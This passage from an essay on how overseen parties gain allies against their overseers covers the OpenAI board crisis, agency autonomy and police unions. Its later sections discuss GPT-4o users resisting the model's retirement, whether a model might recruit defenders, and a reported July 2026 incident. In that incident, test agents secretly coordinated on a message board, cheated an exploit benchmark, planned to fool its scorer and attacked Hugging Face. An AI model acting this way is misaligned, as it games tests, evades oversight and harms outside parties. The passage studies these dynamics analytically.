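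In these examples, people watch each other but do not talk. In the altered crowd, two people now have a threshold of 2. If they agree to move together once the window breaks, each can count the other and the person who broke it. Three people have then joined, so the person with threshold 3 follows, and the riot spreads to all 100. A petition lets a large workforce make this kind of agreement, because people can promise to act if others do.

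Granovetter lists strikes among the model's applications, and expects teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. An invented case shows where such differences come from. A staff member would give up 20 to defend a dismissed colleague, and would lose 100 if fired for it. The chance of being fired falls as more people refuse, so it is 30 per cent when 70 per cent of the staff refuse. Refusing is then worthwhile if

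20 ≥ 100 × (1 − share of staff refusing),

which means that at least 80 per cent must refuse. If a job offer elsewhere would make up half the loss, the threshold drops to 60 per cent. If the offer makes up three quarters, it drops to 20 per cent. With an offer that covers 80 or more, this person will refuse alone.

Refusing as a group gives staff little protection if they are easy to replace. A warehouse that can hire a new shift by Monday can fire any number of people. Staff must also know that their colleagues are committed to refusing, because even a hundred private decisions to refuse cannot reassure someone who has not heard about them.

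### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later added a for-profit arm to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled both and had a duty to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity. Humanity was therefore the principal, the board was the overseer, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was the overseen party. Altman also sat on the board, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, came from outside the company. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* reported that three more directors had left earlier in 2023 and that the board could not agree on replacements.

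The case against Altman came largely from the company's executives. The chief technology officer, Mira Murati, gave Sutskever screenshots and other material, which he put into a 52-page memo for the outside directors. The memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against each other, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Toner testified that the board acted on a pattern of behaviour that included resistance to its oversight. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was used to the board knowing little. Altman denies the charge and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

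On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. The date and much of what follows come from trial exhibits described in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026).

On Friday 17 November, the board announced Altman's dismissal, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Brockman as a director, and he left the company in protest. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley later testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup".

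On Saturday 18 November, hundreds of employees began to show support for Altman online, many with a heart and the phrase "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Meanwhile, the board looked for an ally. Sutskever has testified that the directors discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival AI company whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI, but that practical obstacles soon ended the talks.

On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, rejected D'Angelo's proposed compromise. The board appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and said it stood by its decision. Murati, whom Shear replaced, exchanged messages with Altman through the night. When Altman asked whether to send the board a letter from the employees, she replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors did not care if everyone quit.

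On Monday 20 November, Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered every OpenAI employee a job. Staff wrote to the board that they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Fortune (2023) counted more than 500 signatures that day, and the total eventually passed 750 of about 770 employees. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he had never intended to harm OpenAI.

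On Tuesday 21 November, the two sides reached a deal. Altman and Brockman came back, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and the new directors were Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter's board, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

The board kept its legal power after Sutskever's reversal. Once Altman and Brockman were off the board, four directors remained, and three of them still backed the dismissal. But the reversal showed everyone else that the board was breaking up. Early on Monday, Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board seemed close to resigning, and gave Sutskever's signature as the reason.

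The directors won concessions by holding out. Platformer reported that Altman's side had first demanded that every director resign. By Tuesday, his side had agreed to let D'Angelo stay, accept an independent investigation, give the outgoing directors a say in choosing new ones, and leave Altman and Brockman off the board. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

### What moved the staff

About 97 per cent of the staff signed. Granovetter's warning applies to taking this as evidence of overwhelming loyalty to Altman, because two signatories are known to have had a low opinion of his leadership. Sutskever had wanted him gone for about a year, and according to Ortutay and O'Brien he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. His decision depended less on his view of Altman than on what he expected everyone else to do. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman,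 and she stood by her criticisms in her deposition. Nobody knows how many of the other 750 made a similar calculation.

The staff had a financial reason to want the crisis over, whatever they thought of Altman. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that employees held shares they had rarely been able to sell. A sale was in preparation, but after the dismissal outside investors began pulling out of such deals, and some considered valuing the shares at zero. When the sale closed in February 2024, it valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. An employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the old price could sell them for about $2.8 million.

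The timing fits a financial motive and loyalty equally well, since both gave people a reason to sign. Hetzner (2023) reports in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* that employees had also agreed in writing that OpenAI's charter came before their financial stake. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his shares that weekend, but this is little evidence of how a junior engineer with a mortgage felt. The witnesses at the trial were mostly directors and executives.

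The board's silence about its reasons is easier to document. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a meeting at which Murati and other executives threatened to quit unless the directors explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour behind the decision, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. In Barnard's terms, the board had asked people to accept an order that they could not understand and that seemed to threaten both the mission and their savings.

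Toner blames Murati for part of this silence. Toner says Murati would not take the interim job unless the board could first make its decision look legitimate, and never told her team that her own complaints had helped cause the decision. Toner said that Murati was watching the wind and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Field's evidence supports Toner on one point, because Murati told Altman that the directors had walked her through all their reasons, so she knew them by Monday at the latest. An account from Murati might have persuaded colleagues who distrusted the outside directors, but it might also have come too late, since hundreds of people had already taken sides in public.

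Signing the letter was also a much smaller step than leaving. An employee who cared about the shares had good reason to threaten to quit but little reason to follow through, because a mass departure would probably have made the shares worthless. Some signatories might have stayed if the board had refused to give in. But 97 per cent of staff had signed, so anyone who stayed risked having hardly any colleagues, and Microsoft's offer made leaving fairly safe. Neither the directors nor the staff could tell how many people were bluffing.

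### Whether the board's power was ever real

OpenAI's board had the formal authority to dismiss Altman. The argument that it never had real authority can be set out in five premises:

1. The board wanted OpenAI to go on working towards its mission without Altman.
2. OpenAI could not go on working without most of its researchers and Microsoft's computers.
3. The researchers and Microsoft wanted Altman back, and could carry on the work together without the board.
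4. The board could neither compel them to stay nor replace them in time.
5. No amount of preparation or explanation would have changed what they wanted.

If all five are true, the board could dismiss its chief executive only with permission from the staff and Microsoft.

Toner's statement of the board's aim supports the first premise. She said in an interview reported by Fortune (2023) that the goal was to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission. She also accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to make her restore Altman. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* provides most of the support for the next three premises. It quotes Altman telling an interviewer some months before the crisis that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. Employees could choose among other jobs, and Microsoft was ready to hire them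 all.

The chapter calls employees and suppliers in this position "superstakeholders". They have a large share in future profits, as shareholders do, and they also supply something the company cannot replace. OpenAI's founders designed a board that could resist investors. Ordinary shareholders could not vote the directors out, and in Delaware, where the nonprofit is registered, typically only directors or the state attorney general can sue to enforce the board's duties. But the company then paid its staff and its main supplier in equity, which, on the chapter's account, made them a greater threat to the board than ordinary shareholders were.

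The same design also left the board without natural allies. Directors who dismiss a popular chief executive at an ordinary company can ask large shareholders for public support, but OpenAI's directors answered to humanity, which had no way to support them.

The staff's threat to leave weakened the board even if the directors cared more about restraining Altman than about saving OpenAI. Sutskever testified that when executives warned that the company would not survive without Altman, Toner answered that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Threatening to let OpenAI collapse might have been effective if that would have stopped its work. But Microsoft had offered to hire the researchers, who would have continued under Altman at a company where the board had no authority.

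The weakest premise is that preparation would have made no difference. A good deal of evidence suggests that the board prepared badly. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. His memo named several people as possible witnesses, but he did not speak to those he was asked about, and he took Murati's word for much of its content. The board chose an interim chief executive who would not defend its decision, then replaced her within two days. Platformer concluded at the time that the directors' silence "doomed them". According to WIRED, Sutskever criticised his fellow directors at the trial for rushing, being inexperienced and accepting poor legal advice.

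According to this rival explanation, the board had real power and wasted it. Murati and Sutskever had serious doubts about Altman, and other senior people may have shared them. If the directors had lined up a willing successor, briefed Microsoft and published specific examples of dishonesty, they might have kept the staff from uniting. In the threshold model, it could have been enough to raise the thresholds of the people who would otherwise have acted early, without persuading everyone.

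Platformer reported that the board moved quickly because it expected Altman to use enormous resources to stop it. Sutskever withheld the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. To line up support, the directors would have had to tell people who might warn Altman. Part of the poor preparation therefore resulted from the board's weakness, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

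A time-stamped list of signatures would help most to separate these explanations. If most people signed before they knew of Microsoft's offer, the outside option mattered less than the structural argument implies. Comparing employees who held few shares with those who held many would help show how much the money mattered. Microsoft's internal messages might show whether Nadella would have accepted a well-prepared successor. WIRED reports that he and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors for OpenAI and vetoed at least two, which shows how involved Microsoft was in the settlement but not what it would have accepted on the first day.

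Murati and Sutskever knew the board's reasons better than almost anyone, yet both signed the employees' letter against the board. This is some evidence that a fuller explanation would not have been enough by itself to prevent the revolt. But they signed after the revolt had begun, when standing by the board looked hopeless. They might have acted differently on the Friday Altman was fired if they had had a plan and the support of colleagues.

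On the present evidence, the claim that the board's authority over Altman was "never real" is overstated. The board could not have defeated nearly all the staff and Microsoft combined, but it could perhaps have kept them from uniting, and its authority depended on doing so. A chief executive with fewer allies might have left quietly on the Friday he was fired.

### The board since 2023

OpenAI has since changed its legal structure, but its board still depends on much the same people. In 2025 the company converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance investors' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of others the company affects. Former employees objected while the plan was being discussed, and the company replied, "Our nonprofit isn't going anywhere," in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025). The nonprofit, now the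 OpenAI Foundation, still governs the company, and in May 2026 ABC7 News described Bret Taylor as chair of both.

The nonprofit is certainly richer. During the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, a lawyer for OpenAI put the nonprofit's stake at $200 billion. Musk, an early funder, had accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. David Schizer, a law professor and paid expert for Musk's side, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in deals in 2023 and 2025 without properly assessing what it received in return. The jury sided with OpenAI, and KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that Musk planned to appeal. Musk's claims concerned the use of the charity, so the verdict does not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

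The directors lost in 2023 because too few people were willing to work under their decision, so money alone would not have helped them. Staff and executives now have more to lose from a crisis. Brockman, for example, testified that his shares were worth around $30 billion. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, also told the court that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. A board that shares its staff's priorities will provoke fewer revolts, but it may also give fewer orders that the staff would resist.

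*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* doubts that public benefit status would have prevented the events of 2023, and sees a similar weakness at Anthropic. Anthropic has a trust that is meant to choose most of its directors, but its employees and large technology suppliers hold equity too. The chapter suggests giving staff more shares if the company meets safety goals. However, safety is hard to measure, and some harms may appear long after a three-year bonus has paid out. The chapter also discusses low-cost debt that turns into equity if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute existing owners. The cash raised could pay staff who would otherwise receive shares, but few investors want to lend on such terms.

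Any of these measures would make it easier for a board to overrule its staff and investors, which some scholars see as a danger. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter call the people who control OpenAI and Anthropic "self-appointed mission guardians". The abstract of their paper, posted by LexBlog, says that only the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's had tried such an arrangement before, and that its guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. Anyone who shares this worry would see key staff and investors who can reverse a dismissal as a useful check on unelected directors.

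How useful a staff refusal is depends on what the staff know. People who work with a chief executive every day may see that a distant board has made a mistake. But they may also own shares in the company, be friends with the chief executive, and have heard the chief executive's version of events. In November 2023, most of the OpenAI staff who signed the letter calling for the chief executive's reinstatement had not heard the board's evidence, so the letter is a poor guide to whether that evidence justified the dismissal.

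## Voters, clients and users who defend the overseen

OpenAI's staff could threaten to stop work, but voters, clients and customers seldom have that kind of leverage, because an overseer does not need them to carry out its decision. They can still punish the overseer by voting against the politicians who made the decision, complaining to newspapers or taking their money elsewhere. An overseer that expects this may leave the overseen party alone, even though it has full legal power to act.

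### Pinchot's forests

*The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter, 2001), a history of three American departments between 1860 and 1930, examines how a government agency gets into this position. Its first case is Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the Department of Agriculture, who wanted to take over the nation's forest reserves from the Department of the Interior, charge people for using them and restrict grazing. Joseph Cannon, a leading Republican in the House of Representatives, called Pinchot's bureau a "cheat and a fraud" on the House floor. Members of the committee responsible for public lands applauded and voted with him.

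Two years later, in 1905, Congress transferred the forests to Pinchot's department over the opposition of Cannon, who was then Speaker of the House and arguably the most powerful politician in the country. Pinchot had publicised his bureau's work on a huge scale. With help from friends in scientific and professional circles, he had persuaded much of the press that nobody else understood forestry as well. He had also gathered supporters with little else in common, including women's clubs, the Audubon Society, the Sierra Club, the National Board of Trade, western ranchers' organisations and some of the committee members who had applauded Cannon.

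Pinchot then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that the new law did not provide for. His opponents in Congress protested that a bureau chief was making law, and one complained about his "publicity machine", which posted more than 9 million circulars a year. Congress did little to stop him. Ranchers' organisations had helped Pinchot win control of the forests, and ranchers now had to pay his fees. Allies can free an overseen party from its overseer without gaining any control over that party themselves.

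Carpenter defines autonomy as officials doing what they want while politicians and organised interests defer to them despite preferring something else. The vote of 1905 is a doubtful example. Congress was the overseer, and a majority of its members may have come to agree with Pinchot. If so, Cannon lost the argument with his colleagues, and the majority was not deferring to Pinchot. The fees fit the definition better, because members who openly disliked them still left the bureau alone.

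### Support that politicians cannot ignore

Carpenter argues that an agency's support has to meet two conditions. Politicians must believe that nobody else can do what the agency does, since otherwise they could punish it and get the same service from a rival. Its supporters must also come from different parties, regions and classes.

An agency's supporters can protect it better when they are spread across many districts. In an invented legislature of 100 districts with 1,000 voters each, an agency has 10,000 devoted supporters, who voted for the sitting members but will stay home next time if those members punish it. If the supporters all live in 20 districts, the other 80 members can ignore them. If the same 10,000 are spread evenly, with 100 in each district, they can unseat every member who won by fewer than 100 votes. If 60 members have margins that thin, a majority has reason to leave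 the agency alone.

The Department of the Interior gained little power from having many beneficiaries. It distributed billions of dollars in pensions to Civil War veterans, and its policies benefited people of every class in every state, yet Carpenter calls it perhaps the feeblest agency in American government before the 1930s. On pensions, it did what congressional Republicans and the veterans' organisation, the Grand Army of the Republic, wanted. Veterans presumably wanted their pensions and had no particular reason to care whether the department could run the scheme its own way.

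The department got another chance in 1902, when its new Reclamation Service received more than $100 million to develop dry western land largely as it saw fit. The service squandered the money, and about ten years later Congress put all its projects under outside review. Ellison (1995), in *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy*, traces the service's political support to western members of Congress. He also cites a study by Clarke and McCool that found the service's successor was weaker than Pinchot's Forest Service because it operated in only one part of the country.

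Supporters can also constrain an agency. Following the political scientist James Q. Wilson, Ellison argues that agencies want undisputed control of their field more than bigger budgets. New responsibilities bring new interest groups to satisfy and attract the attention of more legislators.

An agency with its own supporters can resist bad orders as well as good ones. In the same period, the Post Office policed pornography and gambling with the support of various moral reform groups. After 1905, President Theodore Roosevelt and Republicans in Congress tried to use this police power against their political opponents, but postal officials refused.

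Carpenter draws on more than 50,000 pages of documents and data on over 7,000 civil servants, but this evidence comes from three departments whose fortunes were already known. A bureau that keeps getting its way will look more expert and attract more supporters, so its reputation and support may be partly a result of its autonomy rather than a cause. Carpenter also argues that strong reputations rested on real ability. If so, politicians who deferred to Pinchot on forestry were sometimes deferring to someone who knew more about it than they did.

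### Agencies that back each other

Government agencies can also act as one another's allies, and here too it is hard to tell pressure from good advice. Napolio, in *Administrative Constellations*, argues that US agencies issue rules jointly partly to protect the rules from Congress, since a joint rule involves more committees that can block a bill to overturn it. A companion analysis of the president as overseer covers 32 agencies over four presidential terms, starting in 1997. It counts two agencies as a coalition if they issued at least one joint rule during a term, and it uses estimates of how liberal or conservative each agency and president was.

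Pairs of agencies whose politics were far from the president's formed coalitions 28 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for pairs close to the president. The rate was highest, at 30 per cent, for pairs far from the president and close to each other. The pattern was similar in a statistical model that allows for differences between pairs. For agencies unusually far from the president, a typical increase in their closeness to each other raised the chance of a coalition from about 25 to 33 per cent.

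Agencies that expect trouble from the president seem to look for partners. A partner may protect them, because the president then has to spread any punishment over two departments. Each suffers less, unless the president is willing to accept the drawbacks of a harsher punishment.

A partner agency's support may also be evidence that a rule is sound. Joint rules are tedious to negotiate, and a second agency is less likely to take the trouble over a bad one. Suppose a president believes half of the rules agencies propose against the president's wishes are sound. If agencies find partners for 60 per cent of the sound rules and 20 per cent of the unsound ones, three quarters of the joint rules will be sound, and the president has good reason to let more of them through. If partners were equally easy to find for both kinds, a joint rule would be no more likely to be sound than any other.

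In early 2020, the US public health and emergency agencies jointly recommended a slower reopening of the economy than President Trump wanted, and his plan moved partway towards theirs. If their advice was right, their coalition improved his decision.

The White House office that reviews new rules asked for changes to joint rules about 13.5 percentage points less often than to rules from a single agency. It intervened least when the agencies' politics were moderately far from the president's. This fits the idea that coalitions give the president information, because a sceptical president who is open to persuasion has the most to learn from one. Agencies whose politics were furthest from the president's formed coalitions even though they were almost certain to meet resistance, which seems more like an attempt to protect themselves than to inform the president.

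The lower rate of requested changes is weak evidence that joint rules are better. Two agencies checking the same draft may catch more mistakes, but reviewers may be reluctant to oppose two departments at once. The law may have required some of the joint rules, and those would not be evidence of the agencies' strategy.

### A police union asks the voters

In 1966 New York's police took a dispute about oversight directly to the public. The city had had a Civilian Complaint Review Board since 1953, but according to the board's *History*, it began as a committee of three deputy police commissioners. Black New Yorkers had long complained of police brutality, and after riots in Harlem in 1964, the neighborhood's moderate and militant leaders united in demanding civilian review. A new mayor, John Lindsay, then gave the board seven members, four of them civilians. Jacoby (1992), in *How a Campaign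 for Racial Trust Turned Sour*, thinks the new board would not have changed much, because it dealt only with minor breaches of the rules and could not enforce its findings.

The main police union, the Patrolmen's Benevolent Association, announced that it would spend its entire treasury of $1.5 million on abolishing the board. It and the Conservative Party collected more than 91,000 signatures to put the matter to a citywide vote, over three times the number needed. Lindsay had the support of the *New York Times*, the bar association, civil rights groups, Protestant churches and various celebrities. By Jacoby's account, though, the union raised five to ten times as much money as Lindsay's side. At a time when many people were frightened by rising crime, the union told voters that the police could not do their job properly under civilian oversight.

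On 8 November New Yorkers voted by 63 to 36 per cent to abolish the board. Manhattan was the only borough that voted to keep it. Black and Puerto Rican neighbourhoods also supported the board, but few people there voted.

The union may have persuaded many voters, or it may mainly have given people who already distrusted the board a chance to vote against it. Three researchers at Harvard later compared the vote with a survey of a white middle-class neighbourhood in Brooklyn and concluded that race was the most significant factor. Three quarters of their respondents said they would not mind a middle-class Black family living nearby, but more than two thirds thought the Black protest movement was turning violent. Jacoby blames Lindsay for dismissing his opponents as bigots instead of answering them.

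The city's voters were the principal in this case, and they publicly overruled their own overseer, which is very different from an inspector taking a bribe. But the people who most wanted the board were a minority of the city, and a majority vote can remove an overseer that a minority depends on.

Voters may also have given up more than they meant to. Lindsay warned that the wording would stop the mayor, the city council and the commissioner of investigations from looking into complaints against the police, including those about corruption. WNYC's *Police Corruption and the Civilian Review Board* (2016) links this to the case of Frank Serpico, a police officer who told that commissioner about widespread graft. The commissioner declined to investigate further. WNYC says the vote arguably blocked the investigation, but adds that the commissioner could probably have acted lawfully because Serpico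 was not a civilian, so the link is uncertain.

Voters later sided against the union. The city restored civilian members to the board in 1987 and made it entirely civilian in 1993. When a 2019 ballot measure proposed strengthening the board, the union warned that this would "embolden anti-police extremists", according to Reason's *New Yorkers Overwhelmingly Voted To Give a Civilian Oversight Board More Power*. Ballotpedia's *New York City Ballot Question 2, Civilian Complaint Review Board Charter Amendment* reports that almost 75 per cent voted in favour.

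### Bargaining rights and discipline in Florida

A police union can also weaken discipline without going to voters, by negotiating with the employer. Many American police contracts give officers procedural rights that make misconduct harder to investigate and punish. But contracts also tend to raise pay, and well-paid officers have more to lose by misbehaving. A court ruling in Florida made it possible to measure the net effect on misconduct.

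In January 2003 Florida's Supreme Court gave sheriffs' deputies, who work for counties, the right to bargain collectively, which officers in city police departments already had. *Collective Bargaining Rights and Police Misconduct* (Dharmapala, McAdams and Rappaport, 2018) compares the two groups before and after the ruling, using state records of violent misconduct from 1996 to 2015. A change that affected all police equally, such as a rise in crime, would appear in both groups and cancel out.

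After the ruling, violent incidents at sheriffs' offices rose by about 40 per cent relative to the city departments. The starting rate was only about 0.5 incidents per office per year, so a typical office, with 210 officers, could expect about 0.2 more incidents a year, or one more every five years.

In the published version of the study, Dharmapala, McAdams and Rappaport (2022) found a similar rise in misconduct when they counted only incidents involving officers hired before the ruling. This suggests that misconduct rose because officers were less afraid of punishment, not because offices hired worse deputies. Incidents also seem to have increased at offices that never signed a union contract, though less sharply and with weaker statistical support. More careful recording of complaints, which might have made misconduct appear to rise at unionised offices, is an unlikely explanation for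 that increase.

Using similar Florida data, Goncalves compared agencies where officers voted for a union with agencies where they voted against one, and found a much smaller effect that could be due to chance. Dharmapala and colleagues consider the two results fairly consistent, because their study concerns the right to bargain and his concerns the outcome of union elections. Deputies who have the right can use it as a threat without ever forming a union. Both studies cover only Florida, where unions are relatively weak and the law already protects officers under investigation, so the effect could be larger elsewhere.

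### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

An AI company can meet similar resistance when it withdraws a model that people like. GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, had been the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days OpenAI brought the model back, but only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts.

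OpenAI was the overseer here and GPT-4o the overseen party, but the comparison is loose because OpenAI was mainly replacing one product with another. OpenAI also made a safety argument, describing GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o in avoiding "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". The protesters were therefore resisting a change that OpenAI saw partly as a correction.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It said it had earlier restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to a new one and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It was retiring GPT-4o now because newer models were warmer and gave users more ways to adjust their style, and because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure may understate the model's popularity, since it seems to be a share of all users, including non-paying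 users, who could not choose it.

The second protest was bigger than the first, but this time OpenAI did not give way. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) counted posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the retirement on 13 February. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were so worried about losing the model that they built their own versions.

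Carpenter's two conditions plausibly explain the different outcomes. In August 2025, many users had no alternative they considered comparable. By January 2026, OpenAI had spent months making its newer models more like the one they missed, and most people had moved on. The remaining defenders were committed but few. The 61,846 posts Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten each.

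Some users could also keep using GPT-4o after it left ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, it stayed available through the API, which lets programmers connect their own software to OpenAI's models. This was only a partial concession, because four days after the retirement OpenAI removed the API version closest to the one in ChatGPT. Wu notes that the newest remaining version dated from November 2024.

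### Whether the model recruited its defenders

The evidence is very uneven for three easily confused claims about this episode: that users defended a model, that the model's behaviour caused their attachment, and that the model sought their help.

There is little doubt that users defended GPT-4o. OpenAI attributes its return to their feedback, and two studies of their posts describe what they wanted. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user, who had named a companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

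Wu's larger collection covers 38 languages. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent its style or the quality of its answers, 29 per cent the rights of users, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent. A post could count towards two reasons. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, then rechecked the categories most prone to error. Both studies covered only people who posted under the movement's slogan, so they cannot show what ordinary ChatGPT users thought. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts.

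The model's behaviour plausibly caused the attachment, but this is harder to establish. Many users praised its warmth, and The Decoder describes its style as people-pleasing. In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made it excessively flattering. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its removal, which would make the attachment a safety problem in itself.

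But users had also spent up to 15 months building routines and a shared history with GPT-4o, and they might have missed a less warm model too. Some of the protest also seems to have been about how OpenAI removed the model. In Lai's data, 28 per cent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice also made demands about users' rights, compared with 15 per cent of other posts. The two groups showed no clear difference in expressions of grief. Of the 31 posts that described the change in the most coercive terms, such as "forced", about half made demands about rights. These are associations in a small sample.

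An experiment could separate these causes. A developer could randomly assign users a warm or a cool version of the same model for several months, then announce that it was withdrawing both. If the warm version's users protested much more, the model's behaviour would be one cause of the protest. The developer could also vary the notice and choices it gave users, to see how much of the protest came from how it handled the withdrawal.

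Neither study offers evidence that GPT-4o sought its users' help. Lai and Wu analysed what people posted on X, not their conversations with the model. GPT-4o did write its own eulogy, but only because OpenAI asked for one during the launch of GPT-5. Better evidence would be conversations in which the model brought up its retirement unprompted and urged people to act. Even then, researchers would need to check whether it did the same for other products. A model that tends to agree with upset users may agree that retiring it is wrong, just as it might agree about a discontinued phone.

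A model can gain defenders without seeking them. If a developer keeps the versions that users rate most highly, it may select for traits that make people attached, and those people may later defend the model against the developer. Pinchot planned his coalition, but this kind can form without the model or anyone else planning it. A developer can try to prevent attachment by changing how it trains and retires models, but it has to examine the conversations to find out whether a model is asking users for help.

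### How well an AI can persuade people

A study from June 2026 gives some idea of what a model could achieve if it asked people for support. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are especially relevant because an overseen party needs allies who will act, and people often agree with a cause without doing anything for it.

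Recruiting people by stealth looks much harder. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

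If the same is true when a model discusses its own retirement, the model would have to argue its case openly to win many people over. An overseer that can read the conversations should find such appeals fairly easily, but if it can't, for example because people run the model on their own computers, it might not notice until protests began.

Neither result applies directly to a case like GPT-4o. Some of its users considered it a friend, which could make them easier to recruit than strangers discussing economic policy. But a chatbot pleading for itself has an obvious interest in the outcome, which might put other people off. The experiments measured how persuasive an AI can be, but did not test whether a model would try to recruit people without being told to.

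Even a persuasive model would need to win over people whose objections the overseer cannot safely ignore. GPT-4o's users protested more in February 2026 than they had in August 2025, and OpenAI retired the model anyway.

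## AI agents that organised among themselves in July 2026

An AI system may not need human allies if other AI systems will help it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of agents at once, each meant to work alone, but about 1,200 found one another. They set up a message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and divided up the work of cheating on the test. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

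METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the most detailed account of how the agents organised, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its investigators had the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts include each agent's chain of thought, which is the text a model writes for itself as it works. Claims about what an agent believed or wanted are based on that text.

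### A call for help

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a secret string, the flag. Some tasks are accidentally impossible because the weakness doesn't provide a way to reach the flag. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among them.

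On the evening of 8 July, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed signs of other agents at work, so it left a short message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote, "We've found other agents!" PHASEONE10841 did not realise that it had started the exchange, and thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

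The agents soon got their flags by cheating. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer, the program that would mark their work, to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. They called an agent "poisoned" if its transcript already showed the flag. Agents with different tasks therefore shared the problem of how to fool the scorer. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting it.

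About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the founder's task arrived. It had a much larger budget of computation left, so the founder handed over its notes. The successor then sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had at some point received work that began with the successor.

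In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the coordinator had real authority without formal authority. It probably gained this authority from the founder's notes and from having more time than most other agents. But by 11 July its share of assignments had fallen to about 5 per cent, as other agents took charge of the attack on Hugging Face.

### Recruiters, promises and vetoes

Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them. The coordinator appointed certain long-running agents as recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. One volunteer got permission to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Another announced a risky test and never reported back, and the others soon warned everyone not to repeat the test.

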